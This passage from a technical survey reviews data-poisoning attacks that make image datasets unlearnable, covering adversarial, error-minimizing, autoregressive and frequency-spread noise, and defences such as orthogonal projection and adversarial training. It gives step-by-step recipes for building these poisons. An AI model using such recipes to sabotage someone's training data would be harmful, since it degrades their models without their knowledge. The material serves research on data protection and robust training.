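The ResNet-18 victim learned its poisoned training images, classifying 99.99% of them correctly. It classified only 6.16% of the clean originals correctly, about the same as its accuracy on the test set. Removing the perturbation from an image is a small change that usually makes the network misclassify it, so clean images are in effect adversarial examples for this network.

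The score of 6% suggests that what the network learned from adversarial images carries over to natural ones. A network that had learned nothing about clean images would guess and get 10%, so this one must have learned something that leads it to wrong answers. The result for random noise also counts against the idea that adversarial images are too unlike natural ones for anything to carry over, since the images with random noise are unnatural too.

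Fowl and colleagues examined the victim model's errors. With class-targeted poison, the victim confused exactly the pairs of classes that the poisoner had paired. For example, the poisoned aeroplane images contained patterns that the surrogate model classified as cat. The victim learned to associate those patterns with the label "aeroplane", so it classified real cats as aeroplanes.

If that is right, the same images should make good training data under different labels. Fowl and colleagues kept the untargeted poisons and replaced each correct label with the surrogate's wrong prediction. For example, a picture of a dog that the surrogate classified as a cat was now labeled "cat". The victim's clean test accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69% when the labels were the surrogate's full list of class probabilities, and to 78.98% when they were only its top class.

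The new labels are a possible confound because they come from a well-trained model, and a student can learn something from a teacher's answers on almost any images. As a control, Fowl and colleagues had the CIFAR-10 surrogate label photographs of house numbers and trained a network on those. That network reached 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above guessing, so the labels alone carry some information, but not nearly enough to explain 76%.

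Another test used class-targeted images with the surrogate's labels and left out every picture of a cat. The only training images labelled "cat" were then perturbed aeroplanes, yet the trained network could still recognize clean photographs of cats. It could not recognize frogs, because the only images that would have been labelled "frog" were the perturbed cats left out of the training set.

Relabelling is not a useful defence because the victim would need the surrogate model, or enough clean data to train a similar one. A victim with that much clean data would have little need for the poisoned set.

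### Useful features that people do not see

Fowl and colleagues borrowed the relabelling test from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, who had used it to explain why adversarial examples exist. Their argument starts from two definitions. For labels y of +1 or −1, a feature f, meaning any number computed from the image, is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

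$$\text{useful:}\ \ \mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful:}\ \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

In the Gaussian example, with a budget of 0.02, the strong feature is robust and the weak ones are useful but non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues claim that ordinary photographs contain many useful but non-robust features, and that training a network only for accuracy does not favor a tail or an ear over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well. On this account, an adversarial perturbation works by reversing such patterns, and it transfers to other networks because they use the same patterns.

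"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports training a new network on images that had each been perturbed toward a target class and labeled as that class. To a person, the labels look wrong. When the targets were chosen at random, the network reached 63.3% accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, all images of a given class had the same target, so the visible content of an image predicted its training label perfectly. A network that relied on that content would get nearly every test image wrong, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

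They also tested the account of transfer by training five architectures on a set of this second kind, made with a ResNet-50. As the account predicted, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the set.

The same account explains why the adversarially trained surrogate produced such weak poison. That model relies less on brittle patterns, so an attack on it has to change features that a perturbation of 8/255 can barely alter.

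At least some of what looks like speckle in an adversarial perturbation is a faint picture, so "invisible" needs some qualification. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations that several networks gave for the same image, and recognizable shapes emerged, including a frog. The averaging cancels the noise particular to each network's perturbation.

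### The objection that some adversarial examples are only bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that come from quirks of a particular classifier and reflect nothing in the data. These examples do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them with the target labels does not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this result. Their experiments show that useful non-robust features exist and that attacks exploit them, but do not rule out other causes of adversarial examples.

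Nakkiran's perturbations fool the surrogate model they were made against as well as other perturbations do. But an aeroplane altered in this way contains no cat features for a new network to learn under the label "aeroplane", so training on such images should not produce the swapped classes that Fowl and colleagues observed. How well a perturbation fools the surrogate is therefore a poor guide to how well it poisons a new network.

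Another possible explanation of the relabelling results is distillation, meaning that the new network may simply be copying the old one from its answers. In a reply to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a comment in the same discussion, Ilyas and colleagues argued that the effect holds across architectures, so the new network cannot be acquiring the old one's parameters but could be learning features, as they had proposed. They also cited Nakkiran's examples, which were labelled just as consistently but taught a new network very little. The 2021 house-number control supports their view.

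### Theory of learning from perturbations alone

For several years the evidence was entirely experimental. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first proof, for a network with one hidden layer, two classes labelled +1 and −1, and training images that are nearly perpendicular to one another as lists of numbers. Earlier work had shown that such a network, trained for long enough, classifies a new input z by the sign of a simple sum:

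$$F(z) = \sum_{n} \lambda_n\, y_n\, \langle x_n, z\rangle$$

- $\langle x_n, z\rangle$ measures how closely z resembles training image $x_n$ (the products of their matching values, summed).
- $\lambda_n$ is a positive weight.

The most damaging small change to an image follows the gradient of F, and that gradient is Σλₙyₙxₙ, a weighted sum of all the training images in which one class counts as positive and the other as negative. A perturbation that looks like noise is thus a blend of the whole training set. If a second network trains on the perturbed images, with the target labels tₙ, it classifies z by the sign of

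$$\underbrace{\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n\, t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda'_n}}_{\text{visible images, wrong labels}} \;+\; \underbrace{\varepsilon\,\frac{F(z)}{\big\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|}}_{\text{perturbations}}$$

where the λ′ₙ are the second network's own weights. The second term always has the same sign as F, the original classifier. If the target labels are random, the contributions to the first term largely cancel. For a test image that slightly resembles many training images, the first term then shrinks at least as fast as 1/N with the number of images N, and the second only as 1/√N. With enough data the perturbations decide the answer, and the second network agrees with one trained on clean data. The proof makes an exception for inputs that closely match a few training images and hardly resemble the rest.

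Fowl and colleagues' poison differs only in that each image has its correct label, while its perturbation is still aimed at the other class. This changes the plus sign before the second term to a minus. The perturbations are now evidence for the wrong class and the visible images for the right one, and the attack succeeds where the perturbations are stronger.

Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to random noise instead of natural images. In a test with simulated data of 10,000 dimensions, a network trained on 10,000 perturbed noise samples classified 99% of the ordinary data correctly, without training on any of it. When the noise had no perturbations, accuracy was 50%. For handwritten digits, accuracy was about 30%, three times the rate of guessing. For CIFAR-10 it was about 10%, no better than guessing, so for photographs the effect seems to depend on adding the perturbations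 to real images.

The proof also requires perturbations that shrink as the dataset grows, to sizes far below those used in experiments. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proves a similar result for any data distribution, but only for very wide two-layer networks, which are still very different from a ResNet.

### Twenty steps or 250

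Huang and colleagues had tried the same idea a few months before Fowl and colleagues, but it failed. They made error-maximizing noise for each CIFAR-10 image with 20 steps of PGD on a trained ResNet-18, and a network trained on the altered images learned almost normally. Using one shared perturbation per class hindered learning more, but clean accuracy still reached 50% early in training, and a victim could keep that accuracy by stopping then. Huang and colleagues concluded that, among sample-wise perturbations, only error-minimizing noise makes data unlearnable.

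Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, attribute the disagreement to the number of steps, and Fowl and colleagues' own figures for a ResNet-18 victim point the same way:

| Attack used to make the poison (8/255) | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 76.35% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 16.53% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 9.87% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 6.25% |

A 20-step attack falls between the first two rows. A likely reason for the trend is that a few steps are enough to change the surrogate's prediction, but the loss can keep rising long afterward as the patterns of the wrong class get stronger. The victim can also learn from the real object, so weak patterns may have little influence on it. The type of loss matters too. When Fowl and colleagues replaced the usual loss with one Carlini and Wagner designed for evasion, the victim still had 48.4% accuracy.

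The step count probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The two groups trained their surrogates separately, and untargeted poison depends on its starting point, so Huang and colleagues may also have had a weaker set by chance. The random flips and crops can't explain much, because leaving them out with a different optimizer raised the victim's accuracy only from 6.2% to 7.0%. Either way, Huang and colleagues' broad conclusion was wrong. Even the 50-step poison did more damage than their error-minimizing noise, which left the victim with 19.85% accuracy in Fowl and colleagues' comparison.

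### Where the attack stands now

In 2021 no other method in that comparison came close to 6.25%; the generator of Feng and colleagues left 31.1%. Later papers still use the class-targeted version as a baseline, under the name TAP (targeted adversarial poisoning), but it no longer leads. Liu and colleagues tested it against newer methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 victims, all trained with the same random flips and crops:

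| Method | Clean test accuracy | Time to make the poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.45% | – |
| SEP, which uses saved checkpoints of a surrogate | 8.94% | 7.4 hours |
| PIL, Liu and colleagues' own method | 12.87% | 41 seconds |
| TAP | 19.11% | 11.2 hours |
| Error-minimizing noise (Huang and colleagues) | 24.82% | 28 minutes |

The order is somewhat uncertain. With the same dataset, budget and victim architecture, TAP left 7.25% accuracy in Fowl and colleagues' experiments and 19.11% here, so training details can change a result by more than the gap between neighbouring rows. Without flips and crops, TAP left 35.9% and error-minimizing noise 21.4%, which reverses their order. Liu and colleagues note that the field has no agreed way to measure unlearnability.

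The difference in computing time is much harder to explain by training details. TAP takes 250 steps for each of 50,000 images, which requires 12.5 million gradient calculations through a deep network. PIL computes its noise on a linear classifier and takes about a thousandth of the time.

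## Noise that makes training too easy, and why it works

The poisons in the previous section raise a trained model's loss, but the error-minimizing noise of Huang and colleagues lowers the loss on training images until they are almost trivial to classify. A network trained on those images does badly on ordinary ones. Researchers have argued since 2021 about why this works, and several explanations have led to poisons that take less computation to make or to ways of removing poisons.

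### Training the noise and a model together

Training updates shrink as a model's error shrinks. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the output for the correct label is p − 1, where p is the probability that the model gives that label. An image with p = 0.999 therefore hardly changes the parameters. Huang and colleagues reasoned that an image whose loss is already near zero would leave a network with nothing to learn, and they looked for noise with that effect:

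$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\ x_i + \delta_i,\ y_i)$$

The inner minimization chooses the noise for each image, and the outer one chooses the parameters of a surrogate model. Both lower the same loss, whereas adversarial training has a maximization on the inside. For CIFAR-10, the surrogate is a ResNet-18 that starts from random parameters, and the budget is 8/255. The procedure for sample-wise noise is:

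1. Train the surrogate for ten batches on images carrying their current noise.
2. Go through the whole training set and take 20 PGD steps on each image's noise, each step lowering the loss by moving every pixel value 0.8/255.
3. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the noisy images. Stop if it is below 1%, and otherwise return to step 1.

The PGD step is the usual one with a minus sign in front of the gradient term.

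Huang and colleagues found that the surrogate must get only a little training per round. The likely reason is that a fully trained surrogate already has a low loss on clean images, so the noise can reduce it only slightly. A half-trained surrogate still gets many images wrong, so the noise has to add a signal that the surrogate has not yet learned to extract from the image. Tao and colleagues used a fully trained model to generate perturbations toward the correct class, and these did much less damage.

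For class-wise noise, all images of a class share one perturbation, which the algorithm adjusts by one step for each image it visits. A fifth of the training images is enough to compute the noise, and the algorithm stops at a 10% error rate. Computing class-wise noise takes about 10% of the time needed to train a model normally, compared with about 60% for sample-wise noise.

The formula omits the poisoner's goal of degrading the victim's performance on clean images. *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection and adds a term that pushes the surrogate's predictions on clean images toward equal probabilities for all classes. The omission seems to make little difference against ordinary training. The paper's full method, which also trains the surrogate adversarially, left a CIFAR-10 victim with 12.7% accuracy, compared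 with 13.2% for error-minimizing noise.

### One pattern per class, or one per image

Huang and colleagues perturbed every training image and trained ResNet-18 victims from scratch. Clean test accuracy fell as follows:

| Images | Sample-wise noise | Class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 96.02% → 8.22% | 95.98% → 9.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.95% → 16.42% |
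| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 70.96% → 14.81% | 70.50% → 3.95% |
| ImageNet, first 100 classes | 60.42% → 12.20% | 76.52% → 2.70% |

The ImageNet rows had a larger budget of 16/255. The sample-wise ImageNet test had a lower starting accuracy because it used only a fifth of the images.

Random noise served as a control. A separate random pattern for each image had almost no effect. One random pattern per class let the network learn useful content for about 15 epochs, after which its clean accuracy collapsed. A victim could avoid the collapse by stopping training before it, but she would need some clean images to know when to stop, because accuracy on the poisoned images keeps rising. Error-minimizing noise kept clean accuracy below 23% throughout training.

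The result for the random class-wise pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that the images must leave nothing to learn. The pattern was not optimized to lower any loss, yet its fixed link to the label alone was enough to ruin the network in the end.

Class-wise noise also doesn't need to be computed on the images it protects. Huang and colleagues computed it on ImageNet, pairing each CIFAR-10 class with a similar ImageNet class (hummingbirds for birds, zebras for horses), and still reduced the accuracy of models trained on the noisy images to about 10%. Adding only a 16 by 16 patch of noise at a random position in each image reduced accuracy to 19.2%. An 8 by 8 patch was too small to have much effect, and accuracy stayed at 87.2%.

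Class-wise noise is easy to expose. Averaging the images of a class reveals the pattern they share, and anyone who obtains one original image can subtract it from the protected copy to recover the noise, then remove that noise from the whole class.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the network learns class-wise noise because it is tied to the label. They saw no explicit link between sample-wise noise and the label, and attributed its effect to the low loss alone. But the loss is low only for the surrogate. A victim model starts from random parameters, and with ten classes its initial loss is around ln 10 ≈ 2.3 on every image, noisy or clean. Its first updates are therefore large, and their direction must depend on something in the images.

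### Reading the label from the noise

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found the missing link. They took the perturbations from several attacks, without the pictures, gave each one the label of its image, and trained a linear classifier on them. These are the shares of the training perturbations that it classified correctly:

| Training data for the linear classifier | Training accuracy |
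|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 images | 49.9% |
| Noise from the generator of Feng and colleagues | 100% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 100% |
| Adversarial examples, untargeted | 91.5% |
| Adversarial examples, class-targeted | 100% |

A classifier with over 30,000 weights can memorize a lot, so training accuracy alone would be weak evidence. For comparison, the same classifier fits only half of the clean images. A weighted sum of pixel values is enough to recover the label from sample-wise error-minimizing noise, even though the noise may look different on every image. Changing the type of activation function in the surrogate networks made almost no difference.

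Yu and colleagues call such noise a shortcut, by analogy with a network that recognizes cows by the grass around them. (The survey *SoK* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for patterns that a poisoner builds without gradients from a surrogate model.) To test whether an easy pattern is enough by itself, they made one that no model had optimized:

1. Assign each class a different corner of a high-dimensional cube.
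2. For each image, draw a random point near its class's corner. A CIFAR-10 image needs only 25 numbers.
3. Enlarge each number into a uniform patch of 8 by 8 pixels, join the patches and crop the result to the size of the image.
4. Scale the pattern down and add it to the picture.

The scaling gives the noise the same Euclidean length as a uniform change of 6/255, about 1.30 for a CIFAR-10 image. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images had 13.54% accuracy on clean test images, and one trained on altered images from 100 ImageNet classes had 11.0%. The method doesn't use the content of the images and takes under three seconds on one processor core. Error-minimizing noise for the same ImageNet images took almost eight hours on a graphics processor.

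To work, a pattern has to survive whatever the victim does to the images. Yu and colleagues describe linear separability as a sufficient condition for a successful attack, but their own ablation contradicts this. When they drew a separate value for every pixel instead of using patches, the classes were still linearly separable, yet victims who used random crops and flips learned normally. Broad patches survive a shift of a few pixels much better than fine speckle.

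Swapping the noise between images gives the most direct evidence for a shortcut. Liu and colleagues trained networks on poisoned data, then gave each training picture a perturbation taken from another image, often of a different class. The networks predicted the perturbation's label 94.1% of the time for Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise and 96.6% for Liu and colleagues' own, so they relied almost entirely on the noise. The effect was weaker for some other poisons. For a variant of error-minimizing noise designed to withstand adversarial training, the figure was only 17.7%, so separable perturbations alone cannot explain every case.

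### Noise that a linear classifier cannot read

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, built noise that is simple in a different way. In autoregressive noise, each value is a fixed weighted sum of the values before it. The generator moves a 3 by 3 window across the image and fills in the last position from the other eight:

$$\delta_t = \beta_1 \delta_{t-1} + \beta_2 \delta_{t-2} + \dots + \beta_8 \delta_{t-8}$$

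The weights β are the same for all images of a class, with a separate set for each colour channel. The first two rows and columns are random, so each image gets its own noise. The poisoner then scales the pattern to a Euclidean length of 1, which in a CIFAR-10 image is a typical change of 4.6 levels out of 255. She needs no surrogate model or access to other images, and can use the same weights for any collection with the same number of classes.

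A one-dimensional case shows what the images of a class have in common. If each value is the average of the previous two, a sequence starting with 4 and 2 continues 3, 2.5, 2.75, and one starting with 1 and 5 continues 3, 4, 3.5. Half of one value plus half of the next, minus the one after that, is always zero in both sequences, even though they look unrelated. A filter with the weights (½, ½, −1) therefore outputs zero everywhere on noise from this class, but generally not on noise from another. Convolutional networks, the usual type for images, slide small filters of this kind over the picture. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the parameters of a three-layer convolutional network by hand so that it classified the noise perfectly.

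A linear classifier can learn much less from these patterns. Reversing the sign of the random starting values reverses the sign of the whole pattern, so a pattern and its negative are equally likely within a class. Any weighted sum of the pixels therefore averages zero for every class.

A year later, the same group repeated the linear test on eleven kinds of poison in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023). The linear classifier reached 99.9% or 100% training accuracy on ten of them, but only 39.58% on autoregressive noise, less than the 53.88% it reached on clean images. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on the autoregressive images had only 13.77% accuracy on clean test images, so noise need not be linearly separable to work. The group suggests that "simple" describes effective noise better than "linearly separable", and that optimizers usually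 arrive at linear patterns because those are the easiest to find.

How simple a pattern is depends on the network learning it. Zhu and colleagues trained several architectures on the same poisons and measured clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The two fully connected networks in the table have no sliding filters, and every unit takes in the whole image. LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network.

| Victim | Clean data | Error-minimizing | Adversarial examples | Autoregressive |
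|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.45% | 24.17% | 11.21% | 17.41% |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68% | 26.30% | 31.38% | 73.33% |
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 62.12% | 28.54% | 61.03% | 62.02% |
| Fully connected, 2 layers | 56.15% | 32.50% | 55.78% | 56.75% |

Autoregressive noise has no effect on the fully connected networks, as expected from its design. The results for adversarial examples are harder to reconcile with the linear account. Yu and colleagues could separate those perturbations with a linear classifier, but a two-layer network trained on the poisoned images was barely affected. A perturbation that is easy to classify alone may be hard to pick out once it is added to a photograph, because photographs vary much more. The linear test uses the perturbations without the photographs, so it can't detect this.

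### What a poisoned network still learns

If a victim's network learned only the shortcut, its internal features would be useless for classifying clean images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this in the 2023 paper. A classification network turns an image into a list of features, and its final linear layer turns those features into class scores. The researchers retrained only the final layer, using 5,000 clean images, a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set. They repeated this with the network saved after each epoch and reported the best result. As a baseline, the features of an untrained network gave 35.97% accuracy.

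A network trained on class-targeted adversarial examples had below 10% accuracy before retraining and 69.99% after. This agrees with Fowl and colleagues' finding that such perturbations contain real features of the wrong class. The network learns useful features, but its last layer assigns them to the wrong classes. Networks trained with autoregressive noise (58.73%) and random class-wise noise (66.79%) also learned useful features, but only in the first epochs, before the shortcut replaced them. Error-minimizing noise did the most lasting damage, with accuracy of 39.56% for the sample-wise form and 34.09% for the class-wise form, which was slightly worse than no training at all.

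A low test score does not prove that a model has learned nothing from protected pictures, which matters to owners concerned about privacy. The test is less useful to a scraper as a training method. A network trained from scratch on 5,000 clean images reached 82.6% in Yu and colleagues' experiments and 68.8% in Liu and colleagues', so anyone with that many clean images could do about as well or better without the poisoned ones.

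### Projecting the pattern away

If a linear classifier can find the shortcut, a victim can use one to remove it. The method that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call orthogonal projection needs only the poisoned data:

1. Train a linear classifier on the poisoned images for a few epochs. Its weights form a matrix W with one column per class, each as long as an image.
2. Convert the columns of W into perpendicular columns of length 1 that span the same directions (a QR decomposition). Call the result Q.
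3. Replace each image x with what remains after removing those directions, and train the real network on the result:

$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - QQ^{\top}x$$

$Q^{\top}x$ measures how strongly the image points in each of the ten directions, and multiplying by $Q$ turns those ten numbers back into an image, which the method subtracts from the original. For CIFAR-10, this removes 10 of 3,072 dimensions, along with any real image content in them. On clean data, it lowers accuracy by about four percentage points.

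| Poison | Ordinary training | After orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.37% | 90.16% |
| Random noise, class-wise | 10.03% | 90.37% |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 14.49% | 89.98% |
| Synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues | 25.75% | 87.99% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 24.56% | 65.17% |
| Adversarial examples, class-targeted | 7.96% | 14.74% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 13.03% |

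With class-wise noise, the learned weights closely resemble the noise, and projection removes nearly all the damage. Projection fails on autoregressive noise because there is no linear pattern to find. It also fails on adversarial examples, even though their perturbations are perfectly separable when isolated. The victim's linear classifier is trained only on complete images and cannot distinguish the perturbation from the photograph well enough to isolate it. Zhu and colleagues' two-layer network was similarly limited.

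Class-wise error-minimizing noise thus corrupts a network's features more thoroughly than the other poisons here, but it is also among the easiest to remove before training. A poisoner who measured only the network's accuracy after ordinary training would miss both facts.

### Poison from a linear classifier

Liu and colleagues turned the linear account into a design. Perturbation-induced linearization (PIL), the 41-second method from the previous section, starts with a linear classifier f, with no constant term, trained on clean images. It then chooses δ for each image to minimize

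$$\lambda\, \mathrm{CE}\big(f(\delta),\, y\big) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x-\delta),\, \text{uniform}\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.9$$

- CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when f assigns the pattern δ to the image's correct class.
- KL measures how far the prediction for the altered image is from equal probabilities for all classes.

The owner releases x − δ, with the pattern subtracted. The first term makes δ an easy pattern to associate with the label, and the second cancels the evidence a linear model could get from the picture itself. Since f has no constant term, reversing the pattern reverses its scores, so −δ counts as evidence against the correct class. The poisoner in the Gaussian example did the same thing when she shifted weak features against the label. A model trained on these images learns the reversed association and applies it to clean pictures. PIL therefore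 belongs to both families of poison, because it raises the loss of a model trained on clean data and makes it easy for a new model to lower its loss during training. Five architectures trained on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with PIL had accuracies between 12.8% and 20.3%, though like other poisons it does little when much of the training data stays clean.

Liu and colleagues also propose a general explanation, that unlearnable examples push a deep network to behave like a linear model, which is too limited to learn what objects look like. They measure linearity indirectly, using FGSM, a one-step attack that works best when the loss changes in a straight line around an image. They treat a larger drop in accuracy under FGSM as a sign of a more linear network. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with half the images poisoned and compared them with networks trained on the clean images alone. For all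 eight poisons, accuracy dropped more in the networks trained on the mixed data, by 9.6 to 25.4 percentage points for an attack of size 1/255. The difference for autoregressive noise was near the top of that range, at 25.2 points, so the noise doesn't have to be linear for the effect to appear.

The evidence is consistent across methods, but it doesn't separate linearity from other causes of fragility. A network can also be fragile because it relies on faint features, and in the Gaussian example, poison made a model more fragile while hardly changing its clean accuracy. The size of the effect also doesn't reliably indicate the strength of the poison. SEP did the most damage in Liu and colleagues' main comparison but produced the smallest extra drop at 1/255.

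### Mutual information between clean and poisoned features

Zhu and colleagues argue that the linear account is incomplete, because poisons that severely damage deep networks do much less harm to linear classifiers. On CIFAR-10, for example, error-minimizing noise reduced a linear classifier's accuracy only from 39.1% to 32.1%.

Their alternative uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. For two quantities A and B it is

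$$I(A, B) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(A,B)}{p(A)\,p(B)}\right]$$

and equals zero when they are independent. Here A is the list of features that the victim's network computes for a clean image, and B the list for the poisoned version of the same image. If the value is high, the network treats the two versions alike, and what it learned from one should carry over to the other.

Mutual information is hard to estimate between lists of hundreds of numbers, so Zhu and colleagues projected the features onto 2,000 pairs of random directions. Each pair gave one number for each version of an image. They used histograms to estimate the mutual information between these numbers, then averaged the results over all the pairs. Three other estimators gave different values but a similar trend.

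| Training data | Clean test accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45% | 0.712 |
| Random noise | 94.11% | 0.675 |
| Error-minimizing | 24.17% | 0.640 |
| Adversarial examples | 11.21% | 0.587 |
| Autoregressive | 17.41% | 0.562 |
| MI-UE (Zhu and colleagues) | 9.95% | 0.497 |

Across ten kinds of noise, the loss of accuracy and the loss of mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.78. Much of that correlation comes from the two extremes, random noise and Zhu and colleagues' own method. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published figures falls to 0.57.

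Low mutual information could also be a symptom of the network's failure rather than its cause, because a network that classifies poisoned images correctly and clean ones wrongly must compute different features for them. Zhu and colleagues' best answer is an experiment in which they added a term to existing poisoning methods to reduce mutual information while computing the noise. With this term, accuracy after training on images with error-minimizing noise fell from 24.17% to 15.62%, and accuracy after training on adversarial examples fell from 11.21% to 10.01%.

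Their new poison, MI-UE, takes an indirect route because mutual information is hard to optimize. They prove an upper bound on it of the form

$$I \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log \det \Sigma_y\big] + \text{other terms}$$

where $\Sigma_y$ is the covariance of the poisoned features within class y, a measure of how widely they spread. The proof assumes that each class's features lie close to a bell curve. It also leaves a term that Zhu and colleagues treat as constant once the poisoning and training methods are fixed, although new noise could change it. The bound suggests packing the features of each class tightly together. MI-UE alternates surrogate training with PGD as error-minimizing noise does, but the PGD steps make the features of images in one class point the same way and those of different classes point apart.

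The resulting poison is unusually strong. A three-layer fully connected network trained on it reached only 14.2% accuracy, compared with more than 60% when the poison was adversarial examples or autoregressive noise. With the budget halved to 4/255, a ResNet-18 still reached only 10.5%. Computing the noise for CIFAR-10 takes about 3.6 hours.

Zhu and colleagues' own results for adversarial training weaken the case for mutual information as an explanation. Error-minimizing noise lowered mutual information by 0.073 in adversarial training and by 0.072 in ordinary training, but accuracy fell by half a percentage point in the first case and by 70 points in the second. Zhu and colleagues point out that random noise lowers mutual information almost as much under adversarial training, so the part of the drop specific to the poison is smaller. Even so, the drop in mutual information alone is not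 enough to predict the damage.

The explanations conflict less than the papers suggest, because each rests on a different measurement. Yu and colleagues tested the noise by itself, Liu and colleagues tested the trained network's response to an attack, and Zhu and colleagues compared its features. All of these results are consistent with a network that predicts the label from the perturbation. Such a network would give the poisoned images of a class nearly the same features, which is the tight packing that Zhu and colleagues' theorem favours. The explanations do disagree about whether the pattern must be linear. Autoregressive noise shows that it need not be, which rules out the strong version of Yu and colleagues' account. A weaker version still fits the evidence, in which the pattern must only be easier for the victim's architecture to learn than the content of the pictures. Nobody yet has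 a measure that reliably predicts this for a new kind of noise.

### Spreading the noise across all frequencies

A pattern can also be easy to learn and easy to lose. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, looked at where in an image's frequency range the useful part of the noise lies. Low spatial frequencies carry gradual changes such as shading and overall shape, and high ones carry edges and fine texture. A low-pass filter keeps the first and discards the second, which blurs the picture. When Cai and colleagues filtered poisoned CIFAR-10 images before training a ResNet-18, much of the protection disappeared for some methods:

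| Training data | Unfiltered | Low-pass filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66% | 90.41% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 16.42% | 23.56% |
| Synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues | 13.54% | 54.16% |
| FUSE | 9.41% | 10.13% |

Cai and colleagues describe this as a critical failure of existing poisons. That is an exaggeration for error-minimizing noise on CIFAR-10, though on CIFAR-100 accuracy with this noise rose from 3.95% to 28.64%. The unfiltered figures for the two older methods match the original papers to the second decimal, so they probably come from those papers. If so, part of the change may reflect differences between implementations.

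FUSE trains a small generator network to produce noise that works in every part of the frequency range. At each training step, FUSE removes a random band of frequencies from the poisoned image, and the generator must still lower a surrogate classifier's loss using what is left. The generator can't rely on any single band, because that band may be missing. Another term rewards noise whose energy is spread widely over the frequencies. Training also pushes the surrogate's prediction from the low frequencies alone to match its prediction from the high ones, where the noise is naturally more effective.

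When components were removed one at a time, omitting the random removal of bands had the largest effect on filtered images. Accuracy on them rose from 10.13% to 57.35%, but accuracy on unfiltered images rose only from 9.41% to 11.13%. The noise had shifted to the high frequencies, which a test on unfiltered images would barely have revealed. Accuracy on filtered images was 17.00% without the link between low and high frequencies and 15.13% without the energy term.

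FUSE fits the shortcut account, but it encodes the label in each image several times. That redundancy may be why orthogonal projection doesn't help, since a model trained with it on FUSE images had 10.5% accuracy. Cai and colleagues report 10.8% accuracy on FUSE even with adversarial training, which restored accuracy to above 83% for error-minimizing, synthetic and autoregressive poisons in the same comparison.

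## What undoes small poison: robust training, image cleaning and pretraining

A perturbation must be small for people to miss it, which helps the victim. If the poisoner's budget was 8/255, every clean original lies within 8/255 of its poisoned copy. The victim can't tell which nearby image is the original, but she can train a model to classify all of them correctly, or process the copy to remove the perturbation. She can also start from a network that already has useful features and so relies less on shortcuts.

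### Why adversarial training works

Adversarial training recomputes the worst perturbation of each image as the model changes. In the version that Tao and colleagues used, the software takes seven PGD steps against the current model for every batch, then updates the parameters on the perturbed batch. Researchers developed the method to protect finished models from evasion. Theorem 1 of Tao and colleagues explains why it also works against poison. For a finite training set, it comes to this:

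$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)}_{\text{loss on the clean images}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ \max_{\|\delta'_i\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\ \hat{x}_i + \delta'_i,\ y_i)}_{\text{adversarial loss on the poisoned images}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_i = x_i + \delta_i$ is the poisoned copy of image $x_i$, and $\delta'_i$ is the change that adversarial training makes to it. The proof takes four steps:

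1. The poisoner kept $\delta_i$ within ε.
2. The opposite change, $-\delta_i$, is the same size, so it is one of the changes over which the maximum runs.
3. Adding $-\delta_i$ to the poisoned copy gives back the clean image, so the maximum is at least as large as the loss on the clean image.
4. This holds for every image, and therefore for the average.

The victim can compute the right-hand side without any clean images, and minimising it lowers an upper bound on the left-hand side. She needs to know the size of the perturbations but not how the poisoner made them. Tao and colleagues prove the result for data distributions in which each clean example is paired with a poisoned example that has the same label and is at most ε away.

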